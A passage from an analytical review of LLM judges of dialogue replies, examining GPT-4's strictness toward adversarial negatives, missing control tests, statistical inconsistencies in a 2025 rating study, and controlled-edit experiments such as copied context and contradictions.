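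This prompt could make a model reject more replies in general. Its long description of bad replies presents overlap as a warning sign, but good replies also reuse words, as "I was shocked to know that she is your daughter" does. The positive examples may add to the effect, because two of the three are copied lines. A model that learns from them may conclude that a valid reply has to stay very close to what someone has already said, and so reject good replies that bring in something new. The copies could also have the opposite effect by showing that even complete overlap is acceptable, but GPT-4's low rate of false acceptance suggests that this effect was weak.

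Evidence from another task shows that describing one fault in detail can cause false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares three prompts for a judge that looks for errors in written chains of reasoning. With a prompt that listed the possible types of error, the judge caught 48 percentage points more omissions than with a generic one, with no increase in false alarms. A third prompt also told the judge to check for missing premises. This raised detection by another 11 points, but the share of error-free chains in which the judge reported an error rose from 20% to 50%. The *SLIDE* prompt resembles the third one in concentrating on a single fault. The comparison calls for caution, though, because the second prompt also described errors and improved detection without adding false alarms.

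*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines how hints affect LLM judges of AI agents' work. On four of five datasets, hints that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than matching hints that it had succeeded. This fits the idea that judges are easier to push toward rejection than acceptance. But a hint that asserted a fault had much more influence than one that only asked the judge to check for it. The *SLIDE* prompt does not assert that the reply is bad, so its influence may be modest.

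### Two missing control runs

Testing GPT-4 with a neutral prompt would settle much of this. The prompt could ask whether each reply is a valid continuation of the conversation, without mentioning adversarial negatives or giving examples. If GPT-4 then accepted more good replies and more adversarial negatives, and its d′ stayed near 2.80, the original prompt had mainly made it stricter. If it accepted many more adversarial negatives but hardly any more good replies, its d′ would fall, which would mean that much of its success depended on the original prompt's description of adversarial negatives. The second outcome would matter more in practice, because people who use an LLM judge on real conversations seldom warn it about such replies.

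The other missing test is on random negatives, which would need no new data because DailyDialog++ contains five for every context. GPT-4 rejected 97.40% of the replies that borrow words, but without this test we can't tell whether the borrowed words caused the remaining errors. Shared words would make no difference if GPT-4 also rejected about 97% of random negatives, but if it rejected nearly all of them, most of the 2.6% would be due to the overlap. Sai and colleagues could measure how much word overlap hurt their judges only because they tested each one on both kinds of negatives.

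Testing the small trained judge on random negatives would also be useful, since its training data contained only positive responses and adversarial negatives. Two judges trained this way in 2020, BERT+DNN and RUBER-Large, did far worse on random negatives than on adversarial ones. If the new judge has the same weakness, its 91.05% score is a poor guide to how it would handle an ordinary off-topic reply.

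### Three rated replies

*SLIDE* also reports the scores that different judges gave to a few individual replies. Zhao and colleagues converted all the scores to a scale from 1 to 5 and treated those above 3 as positive.

The first reply comes from a conversation about the Dragon Boat Festival. One speaker asks when it is, and the other says it falls on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month. The reply is "I did not hear about that." The English is slightly awkward, but it is a natural response to an unfamiliar holiday, and people rated it 4.70.

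In the second conversation, two people argue about whether to get a pet, and one asks who is going to look after a dog or a cat. The reply, an adversarial negative, is "Will you look after me once I get old?" It repeats "look after" from the question but does not say who would care for the pet, though a generous reader might take it as a joke. People rated it 2.00.

In the third, two people discuss whether to go inside a place to meet someone, and one says that going in is not illegal. The other agrees, saying, "Nothing wrong in going there, so let's go there and meet him." People rated this reply 5.00, the maximum, even though the printed version ends with a stray word, "daughter".

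| Rater | Festival reply (good) | Meeting reply (good) | Pet reply (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.70 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Chiang and Lee's prompt, GPT-3.5 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Chiang and Lee's prompt, GPT-4 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The LLM judges scored the two good replies below 3 in six of eight cases, and scored the pet reply above 3 in only one of four. With a cut-off of 3, false rejection is again the more common error.

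Two of the four judges have only one fault, which is that they are too strict. GPT-4 with Chiang and Lee's prompt and GPT-3.5 with G-Eval both scored the good replies above the bad one, so a cut-off of 2 would sort all three replies correctly. No cut-off would work for the other two judges. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave the festival reply and the pet reply, which is the bad one, the same score of 2.25, and scored the meeting reply lower. GPT-3.5 with Chiang and Lee's prompt gave the pet reply its highest score.

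GPT-3.5 scored the pet reply 4.00 with Chiang and Lee's prompt but only 1.25 with G-Eval, a gap that covers most of the scale. The same model can therefore accept or reject an adversarial negative depending on the prompt. A single reply cannot show which prompt is better in general, and Zhao and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the strengths of their own method.

### Other tasks and newer models

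LLM judges can also be far too lenient. Jain and colleagues had 14 LLMs check feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). By the formulas above, it was less lenient than a hypothetical judge at exactly 96% and 25% (c of −0.4 versus −1.2), but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid (d′ of about 1.1 for both).

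*SLMJury* (2026), which tested smaller LLMs as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, also reports leniency. In about 60–65% of their errors, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer.

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), by contrast, behaved much like GPT-4 in *SLIDE*. It graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, as did two of the paper's authors. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the two authors considered correct and accepted about 3% of those they considered incorrect. It sometimes rejected an answer that was consistent with the facts but left out details. A dialogue judge could make a similar mistake with a short or indirect reply that people find adequate.

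LLM judges are therefore lenient often enough that GPT-4's strictness on DailyDialog++ cannot be a fixed trait of such judges. The tasks differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. One plausible reason is that spotting invalid feedback on a program often requires tracing the code, while a reply about a CCTV camera looks out of place as soon as it is read with the conversation.

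The figures in *SLIDE* and *DRE* are for models from 2023 and early 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. No one appears to have published classification results on DailyDialog++ for a model from 2025 or 2026. *DRE* also tests some newer models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1, but only for rating replies, so their rates of false acceptance and false rejection are unknown.

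*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) has the closest test of a recent model, using 50 human-rated samples from the original DailyDialog. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the three judges tested, but even after extensive work on the prompt, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The samples did not come from the adversarial set, and correlation does not measure how strict a judge is. Newer models may be better at separating good replies from adversarial negatives, but greater ability would not by itself make them less strict, since GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3.5 and almost equally strict.

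## The 2025 rating study that reports LLM judges struggling

GPT-4's high rejection rates come from tests in which it gave a yes/no verdict. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate replies on a scale, and concluded that LLM judges still struggle with adversarial negatives. They released a first version of the paper in April 2024 and published a revised one in 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a major conference on language processing.

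The study's figures do not support its conclusion that LLM judges struggle. The GPT judges agreed with people about as well on a test set with adversarial negatives as on one with random negatives. Most of the qualities they rated also have little to do with whether a reply fits the conversation, and errors in the published tables make the figures hard to trust.

### Two test sets and four ratings

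Both sets contain positive responses, along with random negatives in the standard set and adversarial negatives in the adversarial set. Each set has 400 context-reply pairs from each of three collections of conversations, for 2,400 pairs in all. The collections are DailyDialog++; PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays a character with a short profile; and TopicalChat, in which the speakers discuss subjects such as music or sport. The paper does not give the share of positive responses in either set.

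Three people, each with at least a master's degree in computer science, rated every reply from 1 to 5 on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. The human score for each criterion was the average of their three ratings. Yang and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa was 0.64. If two raters would agree on 20% of the replies by chance, a kappa of 0.64 means that they agreed on about 71%. In *SLIDE*, Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.53 for the same four criteria.

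Yang and colleagues ran both G-Eval and LLM-Eval with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. For each judge, they calculated the correlation with the human scores on each of four criteria and averaged the results.

### Correlations on the standard and adversarial sets

The table gives the averaged Pearson correlations for the four plain GPT judges, meaning those whose prompts contain no outside help.

| Dataset | Judge | Standard set | Adversarial set | Change |
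|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog++ | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.3418 | 0.3294 | −0.0124 |
| DailyDialog++ | G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.4321 | 0.4298 | −0.0023 |
| DailyDialog++ | LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.3548 | 0.3501 | −0.0047 |
| DailyDialog++ | LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.4315 | 0.4691 | +0.0376 |
| PersonaChat | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.4891 | 0.4551 | −0.0340 |
| PersonaChat | G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.5241 | 0.5123 | −0.0118 |
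| PersonaChat | LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.4648 | 0.4450 | −0.0198 |
| PersonaChat | LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.5321 | 0.5269 | −0.0052 |
| TopicalChat | G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.4995 | 0.4774 | −0.0221 |
| TopicalChat | G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.5314 | 0.4995 | −0.0319 |
| TopicalChat | LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.4837 | 0.4512 | −0.0325 |
| TopicalChat | LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.5008 | 0.5178 | +0.0170 |

If words reused from the context misled these judges, they would score some adversarial negatives higher than people did, and their correlations with human ratings would fall on the adversarial set. Ten of the twelve correlations fall, but by no more than 0.034. On DailyDialog++, the only one of the three datasets with adversarial negatives written by people, the correlation hardly changes for G-Eval with GPT-4 and rises for LLM-Eval with GPT-4.

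These changes are smaller than the ones chance would often produce. A correlation from 400 replies is an estimate, and another 400 replies would give a somewhat different one. Its typical error is roughly

standard error ≈ (1 − r²) / √(n − 1)

The standard error of a correlation is about 0.04 for r = 0.43 and n = 400. The difference between two such correlations has a larger standard error, about 0.055, because both vary. A difference would have to reach about 0.11 to be unlikely to occur by chance, and the largest change in the table is about a third of that.

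Ten of the twelve changes go in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the changes were independent. All four judges scored the same replies, so a slightly harder sample of 400 would lower all four correlations together. The pattern also disappears with Spearman's coefficient, where six correlations rise and six fall. Across the whole table, the Pearson correlations fall by 0.01 on average. With only three independent samples, that is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 0.07 to a rise of about 0.05.

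DEB, the small judge from 2020, shows how much a judge's correlation can fall when shared words mislead it. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad replies, its error rates on DailyDialog++ correspond to a correlation with the yes/no labels of 0.77 when the bad replies are random and 0.37 when they are adversarial, a loss of about half. Correlations with labels and with ratings are not directly comparable, but a GPT judge that lost half would drop from 0.43 to about 0.22, which a test of this size would detect.

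Falls as small as those of the GPT judges can also have other causes. BERTScore is an automatic measure that compares a reply with a reference reply and does not use the context, yet its correlations fell by 0.036 to 0.061, more than those of any GPT judge. Word overlap may explain part of BERTScore's fall, because an adversarial negative can share words with the reference as well as with the context, but ordinary variation between samples may also contribute.

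Yang and colleagues base their conclusion largely on a different comparison, in which their own method correlates better with people's ratings than the plain GPT judges do. Their method adds a graph of the sentences' meaning and a small judge's score to the prompt. The result shows that the plain judges could be improved. But the method also does better on the standard set, so the comparison does not show a weakness specific to adversarial negatives.

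### Impossible p-values and round-number shifts

The tables print a p-value beside each correlation. This is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong by chance if the true correlation were zero. Many of the printed values are impossible. For LLM-Eval with GPT-4 on the adversarial set of DailyDialog++, the correlation is 0.4691 and the p-value 0.2355. The usual test starts from

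t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.469 and n = 400, t is 10.6 and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. At the same correlation, a p-value of 0.24 would fit a test with about eight replies.

The problem affects more than one cell. With 400 replies, any correlation above 0.10 has a p-value below 0.05. Every correlation in the three tables is above 0.10, yet 8 of the 24 p-values for the table above are greater than 0.05. A different sample size would not explain them, because on the same replies a stronger correlation must have a smaller p-value. On the standard set of PersonaChat, LLM-Eval with GPT-4 has a correlation of 0.5321 and a p-value of 0.8127, while the word-matching measure ROUGE-2 has a correlation of 0.2016 and a p-value of 0.0183. Averaging over criteria does not explain them either. For the judge with the p-value of 0.2355, the correlations on the four criteria range from 0.457 to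 0.484, and each would have a tiny p-value by itself.

Some p-values in the published version are listed beside the wrong correlations. The first version by Yang and colleagues gives 36 p-values for nine word-matching and similarity measures on PersonaChat. The published version lists the same 36 values beside those measures' correlations on TopicalChat.

A comparison of the two versions casts doubt on the correlations as well, so the problem may not be limited to a clerical slip in the p-values. The first version used a smaller evaluation, with 300 pairs and two criteria, and its adversarial set contained no positive responses. Correlations from such different data should differ by irregular amounts, but on PersonaChat many differ by exactly 0.1000 or 0.2000.

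| Measure on PersonaChat | Set | First version | Published version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Standard | 0.1063 | 0.2063 | 0.1000 |
| BLEU-1 | Adversarial | 0.0764 | 0.1764 | 0.1000 |
| The paper's small judge alone | Standard | 0.2668 | 0.3668 | 0.1000 |
| The paper's small judge alone | Adversarial | 0.2954 | 0.3954 | 0.1000 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | Standard | 0.2891 | 0.4891 | 0.2000 |
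| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | Adversarial | 0.2551 | 0.4551 | 0.2000 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | Standard | 0.3241 | 0.5241 | 0.2000 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | Adversarial | 0.3162 | 0.5123 | 0.1961 |

For seven measures, the difference is exactly 0.1000 or 0.2000 in all four columns (Pearson and Spearman on both sets). G-Eval with GPT-4 on DailyDialog++ is also exactly 0.1000 higher, at 0.4321 compared with the earlier 0.3321. The published version does not explain the pattern, and readers cannot tell from the tables alone how it arose. Yang and colleagues say their code and data are public, so anyone could recalculate the correlations if the release includes the individual scores.

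Results from the same research group also differ widely. *SLIDE* reports a correlation of 0.641 for G-Eval with GPT-4 on DailyDialog++, using 600 pairs, the same four criteria and the same version of GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues averaged the four human scores before calculating the correlation, which removes some noise and would raise the result. Still, the 0.21 gap is far larger than any difference between the standard and adversarial sets. The choice of replies and how ratings are combined seem to matter much more than the kind of negative.

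If the published correlations are right, they show no clear weakness with adversarial negatives. If they are wrong, they are not evidence for one.

### What the four criteria ask

Even accurate correlations would be a poor test of whether GPT-4 accepts irrelevant replies. The prompts for naturalness, coherence and engagingness include the context but no instruction to compare the reply with it, so an irrelevant reply can deserve a high score on all three. The groundedness prompt does include such an instruction, but the comparison is about whether the reply uses facts from the context, not whether it fits the conversation. "I paint in my free time" is a good answer to a question about hobbies, but it contains no fact from the context. An irrelevant reply that repeats a fact from the context could get a higher groundedness score.

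Averaging over the four criteria then hides most of any drop in the correlation for groundedness. If adversarial negatives took a judge's correlation with people on groundedness from 0.43 to 0 and left the other three criteria at 0.43, the average would fall only to 0.32. That drop of 0.11 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance in a test of 400 replies. The comparison with DEB is therefore somewhat generous to the study, since a judge could be badly misled about relevance and still lose much less than half of its average correlation.

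An appendix gives separate correlations for each criterion, which should show whether adversarial negatives hurt groundedness more than naturalness, but the numbers are strangely regular. For all 26 measures in the table, on the standard set of PersonaChat, the Pearson correlation for naturalness is between 97.5% and 97.7% of the four-criterion average, and the correlation for coherence is between 102.3% and 102.5%. BLEU-1 counts words shared with a reference, while GPT-4 reads the reply and the context, so there is no obvious reason for both to be worse at naturalness than at coherence by the same proportion. The correlations for individual criteria are therefore no more reliable as evidence than the averages.

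Vague criteria can also lower a correlation without anyone misjudging a reply. "Coherence" may be taken to mean that a reply makes sense in itself or that it follows from the conversation. If the raters use the second meaning and GPT-4 uses the first, they will disagree about every fluent but irrelevant reply, even though GPT-4 might call the same reply invalid if asked.

An example in *DRE* shows how this can happen. Someone asks, "How was your weekend trip to Paris?", and the reply praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. Zhao and colleagues report that an LLM without help from a small judge gave this reply 4.3 out of 5, against 4.5 for a reply about the Eiffel Tower and French cuisine. The LLM had to give one overall score based on the same four criteria. The Great Wall reply is natural, well formed and lively, so it fails at most one of them. Its high score is therefore close to what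 those criteria call for, though too high for a reply that doesn't answer the question.

### Test replies that GPT-4 wrote

For PersonaChat and TopicalChat, Yang and colleagues used replies that Zhao and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for *SLIDE*, with five positive responses and five adversarial negatives for each context. An LLM checked these replies before they entered the test set, which may have removed the ones that LLM judges get wrong.

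The two papers describe the check differently. According to *SLIDE*, an LLM classified the positive responses, and GPT-4 wrote replacements for any classified as invalid. According to the pseudocode in *DRE*, Zhao and colleagues used an LLM to check both the positive responses and the adversarial negatives, and repeated the generation until both passed. Neither paper names the LLM used for the check.

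The procedure in *DRE* excludes any adversarial negative written by GPT-4 that the checking model takes for a valid answer. A judge built on the same or a similar model would then reject nearly all the remaining negatives, because the dataset no longer contains its likely mistakes. Checking the positive responses similarly removes good but unusual replies that an LLM would reject, so the judge would also make fewer false rejections, which were GPT-4's main error on DailyDialog++.

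In *SLIDE*, Zhao and colleagues report that annotators checked a sample of 1,200 generated replies and found over 98% appropriate to their contexts. It is unclear what this confirms, because an adversarial negative should not be appropriate to its context. Either the sample contained almost only positive responses, in which case nobody verified that the negatives were irrelevant, or "appropriate" means that the reply matched its label.

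GPT-4 may also favor its own writing when it judges replies that it wrote. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues did not use GPT-4 as a judge on PersonaChat and TopicalChat in *DRE*. They also had native speakers revise the test replies. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 on both collections and do not mention any such revision.

Zhao and colleagues suggest in *SLIDE* that judges based on GPT-4 do best on text from GPT-4, but the evidence is mixed. With their own simple prompt, GPT-4's correlation rises from 0.709 on DailyDialog++ to 0.737 on PersonaChat and 0.745 on TopicalChat. But Gemini's also rises, from 0.660 to 0.719 and 0.701, though Gemini wrote none of the replies. With Chiang and Lee's prompt, GPT-4's correlation falls from 0.723 to 0.701 and 0.678.

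The LLM check makes a weakness harder to find, so the nearly flat correlations on PersonaChat and TopicalChat don't prove that LLM judges handle adversarial negatives well in general. A large drop despite the filtering would have been strong evidence of a weakness.

### Doubtful labels

Yang and colleagues give three adversarial negatives to illustrate the difficulty, and not all of them are clearly bad replies. In one conversation, two acquaintances ask about each other's year, and one asks Kevin, "Do you have a girlfriend at school?" The reply is "Are you still in touch with any of your old school friends?" Its failure to answer the question is a reason to reject it, but it stays on the subject of school and relationships, and someone who did not want to discuss a girlfriend might well avoid the question this way.

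The reply about Singapore as a place to live, in the conversation about sightseeing, can also be read generously, but the third example cannot. In it, someone in a laundromat asks what to do about change for the machines, and the reply is "In our factory, there are 50 electrical machines."

The negatives that GPT-4 wrote vary in the same way. *DRE* prints one from a conversation in which two people trade surprising facts, first that art, music and poetry were once Olympic sports and then that a 224-word palindrome exists. The supposedly irrelevant reply is "Did you know that many famous musicians started their careers in gospel choirs?" It doesn't mention the palindrome, but another surprising fact about music is a reasonable reply here. A reply about "one of the best pizzas" of 2018, in a conversation about one of the best films of 2018, is much more clearly irrelevant.

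Such examples are probably a minority, since Lee and colleagues found only 1.4% of human-written adversarial negatives to be valid. Doubtful labels also do less harm in a rating study than in a yes/no test, because a rating study uses the label only to decide which test set a reply belongs to. A yes/no test marks a judge wrong for answering "Positive" to the question about school friends. In a rating study, people might give that reply a 3, and a judge that also gives it a 3 agrees with them.

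The three printed examples are errors by a small trained judge that read the sentences without the meaning graphs, not by an LLM judge. Yang and colleagues specify this in the first version of the paper, but in the published version they state only that the replies were wrongly classified as positive without the graphs. The published paper gives no GPT judge's score for any individual reply, so it contains no example of GPT-4 accepting an adversarial negative.

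### How GPT-4 can reject bad replies and still correlate modestly

The yes/no tests and the rating study used the same November 2023 version of GPT-4, so a change of model does not explain their different conclusions. Much of the difference comes from the use of correlations, which are lowered by both false rejections and false acceptances. On a test with equal numbers of good replies and adversarial negatives, GPT-4's error rates in *SLIDE* correspond to a correlation of 0.79 with the yes/no labels. Nearly all the lost agreement comes from good replies that GPT-4 rejected. Removing these false rejections would raise the correlation to 0.97, while removing only the false acceptances would raise it to 0.82.

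Using ratings lowers the correlation further, because a judge now has to match people's distinctions among good replies, such as whether one is a 4 or a 5 for engagingness, and among bad ones. Raters also often differ, which adds some noise to the human scores. A judge could therefore reject almost every adversarial negative and still have a correlation of 0.43 on the adversarial set. The standard set supports this reading, since the correlation there is also 0.43 even though none of its negatives were written to borrow words from the context.

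GPT-4 could still accept more adversarial negatives when it isn't warned about them. The yes/no prompt in *SLIDE* includes a warning, but the rating prompts that Yang and colleagues print do not, and ratings on four vaguely related criteria would reveal little of any increase. A better test would compare the average scores that each judge gave to positive responses, random negatives and adversarial negatives. If reused words mislead unwarned judges, those judges should score adversarial negatives well above random ones, and by a wider margin than people do. Yang and colleagues collected the ratings needed for this comparison but published only correlations.

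## Controlled edits: repeated context, contradictions and inserted words

In a controlled edit, researchers change one property of a reply and score it again. This gives better evidence of cause than correlations, which cannot show which of the many differences between replies affected a judge's scores. Few published edits isolate one property perfectly, though, because changing a reply's words usually changes its meaning or subject too.

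### Random replies and contradictions

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven LLM judges, not including GPT-4. They took human replies from DailyDialog and PersonaChat, along with versions that other researchers had made worse in particular ways, and counted how often a judge's score fell by more than a set threshold:

R = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, where yᵢ = 1 if qᵢ − pᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise

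Here qᵢ is the score of an original reply, pᵢ is the score of its edited version, N is the number of pairs and θ is the threshold. A judge that clearly marked down every edited reply would have an R of 1. The table covers four of the edits:

- A random reply replaces the original with a line from another conversation or from earlier in the same one.
- A replaced name swaps the name of a person, place or other entity for a different one.
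- A contradiction negates the reply's verbs, or changes whom or what it refers to, so that it conflicts with the context.
- Repetition repeats part of the reply several times. It copies from the reply itself, not from the context.

| Judge | Random reply | Replaced name | Contradiction | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Bison (Google) | 0.623 | 0.391 | 0.529 | 0.127 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.391 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.139 |
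| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 0.429 | 0.337 | 0.529 | 0.016 |
| Tulu-13B | 0.419 | 0.274 | 0.523 | 0.060 |
| Chimera-13B | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.535 | 0.068 |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.282 | 0.002 |
| Baize-13B | 0.043 | 0.097 | 0.214 | 0.003 |

The judges rated relevance for the first three edits and understandability for repetition. ChatGPT marked down 39.1% of the random replies but only 10.2% of the contradictions. There were over 1,000 pairs of each kind, so chance does not explain the gap. The threshold does not explain it either, because it was lower for contradictions (0.2) than for random replies (0.3), which made contradictions easier to catch.

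A reply can fit a conversation topically, by being about the same subject, and logically, by being consistent with what the speakers have said. A random reply usually does neither, while a contradiction fits only topically. ChatGPT's scores depended much more on topical fit than on logical fit.

This is not necessarily a mistake. The prompt didn't define "context relevance", and a reply that contradicts the context is still about the context. Negating a verb can also leave a good reply, since both yes and no are reasonable answers to a question like "Do you like dancing?"

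Unlike these contradictions, most adversarial negatives reuse the context's words but change the subject. The reply about pushing up the window has nothing to do with exercise, so a judge that checks only whether a reply is on topic could reject it. The reply that asks Kevin about his old school friends is on topic, so to reject it a judge has to recognize, at least roughly, what the question called for. ChatGPT's low score on contradictions suggests that it would do worse on irrelevant replies that stay on topic, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any.

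All five open-source models did the opposite, marking down contradictions more often than random replies. The lower threshold may explain part of this, but the scoring method may explain more. Each score was the probability of a "Yes", and a reply full of added "nots" might make "No" more likely as the next word whether or not the model had detected a contradiction.

A judge can have a low R and still reject the edited reply. Suppose a judge gives a good reply a score of 0.25 and a random one 0.01. It has ranked them correctly and would reject both at a cut-off of 0.5, but the drop of 0.24 is below the threshold and counts as a failure. A strict judge can therefore appear insensitive to the edit. Comparisons between the proprietary and open-source models are also unreliable, because ChatGPT and PaLM-2 rated replies from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled those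 ratings before applying the thresholds.

In one of their edits to whole conversations, ChatGPT rewrote a chatbot's replies so that each included part of what the human had just said. The judges then rated how engaging the conversation was. ChatGPT's rating fell by more than 0.1 in 9.0% of cases, PaLM-2's in 28.5% and LLaMA-2-Chat's in 44.5%, so ChatGPT seldom penalized a chatbot for parroting the other speaker. R counts only falls, so we can't tell from it whether the borrowed words ever raised a score.

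### Copies of the last line

A direct test of borrowed words came in January 2025. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, checked how often a judge ranks a manipulated reply above the true one. In one of their conversations, two thirsty people decide to get a drink, and one asks, "What did you want to drink?" The true reply is "I was thinking about getting a soda." They built two manipulated replies by repeating the context:

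- The bare copy repeats the question, "What did you want to drink?"
- The copy with answer repeats the question and then gives the true reply.

They did this for 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. The Topical-Chat conversations are grounded, meaning that the speakers received facts to talk about. This allowed a third manipulation there, reciting one of the facts as the reply.

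The plan was to compare three kinds of judge, but DialogRPT, a set of models trained on Reddit data such as upvotes, was not run on the repetition test. On DailyDialog, its overall scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.016 with human ratings, which means almost no agreement. This coefficient is the share of pairs of replies that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. UniEval, a trained judge of about 800 million parameters that answers yes/no questions about a reply, reached 0.349, and a prompted GPT-4o reached 0.562.

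The table gives the share of context repetitions that scored higher than the true reply, averaged over the types of repetition. Vasselli and colleagues took the prompted LLMs' scores both as whole numbers from 1 to 5 and as the probability-weighted average that G-Eval uses.

| Judge | DailyDialog, whole numbers | DailyDialog, weighted | Topical-Chat, whole numbers | Topical-Chat, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
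| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43% | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 39% | 40% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

UniEval, which has only one way of scoring, preferred the repetition in 76% of cases on DailyDialog and 4% on Topical-Chat.

Ties appear to count as errors by the judge, which inflates the figures from whole-number scores. Vasselli and colleagues also attribute another result to frequent ties: with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, the true reply with "user:" added in front beat the unaltered true reply 86% of the time. Ties probably also explain why GPT-3.5's figure on Topical-Chat fell from 40% to 9% with weighted scores, since weighting breaks ties.

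The 76% for UniEval on DailyDialog looks like the similarity shortcut again, and Vasselli and colleagues explain it that way. They attribute the fall to 4% on Topical-Chat to its longer true replies, which average 22.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with 7.8 in DailyDialog and so contain more to weigh against a copy. But UniEval was also trained on examples built from Topical-Chat conversations, and the team had to reword its questions for DailyDialog, which has no facts to ask about. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the fall to the facts in Topical-Chat.

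An appendix reports separate results for the two kinds of copy, using five versions of GPT on DailyDialog. It also reports results for fixed replies such as "Hello", which, like the copies, don't answer the question, but contain none of its words. Comparing the fixed replies with the bare copies is close to the control that was missing from the yes/no tests of GPT-4.

| Judge (version) | "Hello" | "fantastic! how are you?" | Bare copy | Copy with answer |
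|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 4% | 3% | 60% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 3% | 5% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 1% | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 1% | 2% | 1% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Repeating the context made a large difference for GPT-3.5. It almost never scored an unrelated greeting above the true reply, but the November 2023 version scored a bare copy of the context at least as high as the true reply in 60 of 100 conversations. Repetition made no difference for the three versions of GPT-4, where the bare copy did no better than "Hello". A copy that also included the true reply did somewhat better, but a judge that scores it as high as the true reply alone is failing to penalize clumsiness rather than irrelevance.

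In *SLIDE*, GPT-3.5 from the same month accepted only 8.99% of adversarial negatives. The two results are compatible because a copy, unlike most adversarial negatives, repeats every word of the last line and keeps its subject. A copy also counts as beating the true reply when their scores are tied, even if both are low. GPT-3.5's strictness in *SLIDE* suggests that low scores for true replies may have helped the copies.

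The prompt made the test easier for the LLMs because it reserves the top relevance score for replies "without introducing unnecessary tangents or needless repetition", whereas the prompt in *SLIDE* labels two exact copies as positive. An exact copy is also easier to notice than a reply about fifty electrical machines in a factory. The results therefore show that GPT-4 does not reward exact copying, the crudest kind of overlap, when its instructions discourage it.

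### False answers and negated answers

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, used two datasets in which a reply's word overlap with a reference reply is a poor guide to its quality. Adversarial negatives share words with the context instead, so these datasets test something different.

KdConv-ADV consists of Chinese conversations. Half have questions with one correct answer, and half have open questions. For each conversation, GPT-4 wrote five replies, people edited them, and the three that shared the fewest words with the reference went into the dataset. The replies are good for the open questions and false for the others. DSTC7-ADV is about the contents of short videos. Its false replies keep most of the reference's words but reverse its meaning, as when "there is only one person" becomes "there is not only one person".

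In two examples from KdConv-ADV, ChatGPT rated a false reply that gave the expected kind of information above a true one that gave none. In the first, one speaker asks where in Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki comes from, and the other replies that he is from Taipei. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT gave this reply 0.9 for relevance and 1.0 for consistency. In the second, one speaker asks whether the other has seen a certain film, and the other replies that they haven't and don't know much about it. This is a good answer, but ChatGPT gave it only 0.5 for relevance. If such ratings are common, they would help explain why LLM judges reject so many good replies in the yes/no tests.

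The Taipei reply also shows how a wrong answer can deserve a high relevance score, since it is on topic and the right type of answer. For this dataset, Liu and colleagues did not give ChatGPT the relevant facts, such as where Miyazaki comes from. On the questions with one correct answer, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.08 with human scores, averaged over four criteria. This low correlation seems to reflect missing knowledge more than a bias toward particular words.

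For DSTC7-ADV, ChatGPT did receive a description of each video. Its average correlation was 0.39 on the whole dataset and about zero on the negated replies alone. The second figure means little because all of those replies are wrong, and if people give them similar low scores, a judge has hardly any variation to match. The individual scores are more informative. When the video showed one man, ChatGPT gave "in this clip there is only seven persons" 0.9 for consistency, compared with 1.0 for the correct count. That deduction is far too small, which agrees with its low R on contradictions.

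### Query words inserted into search passages

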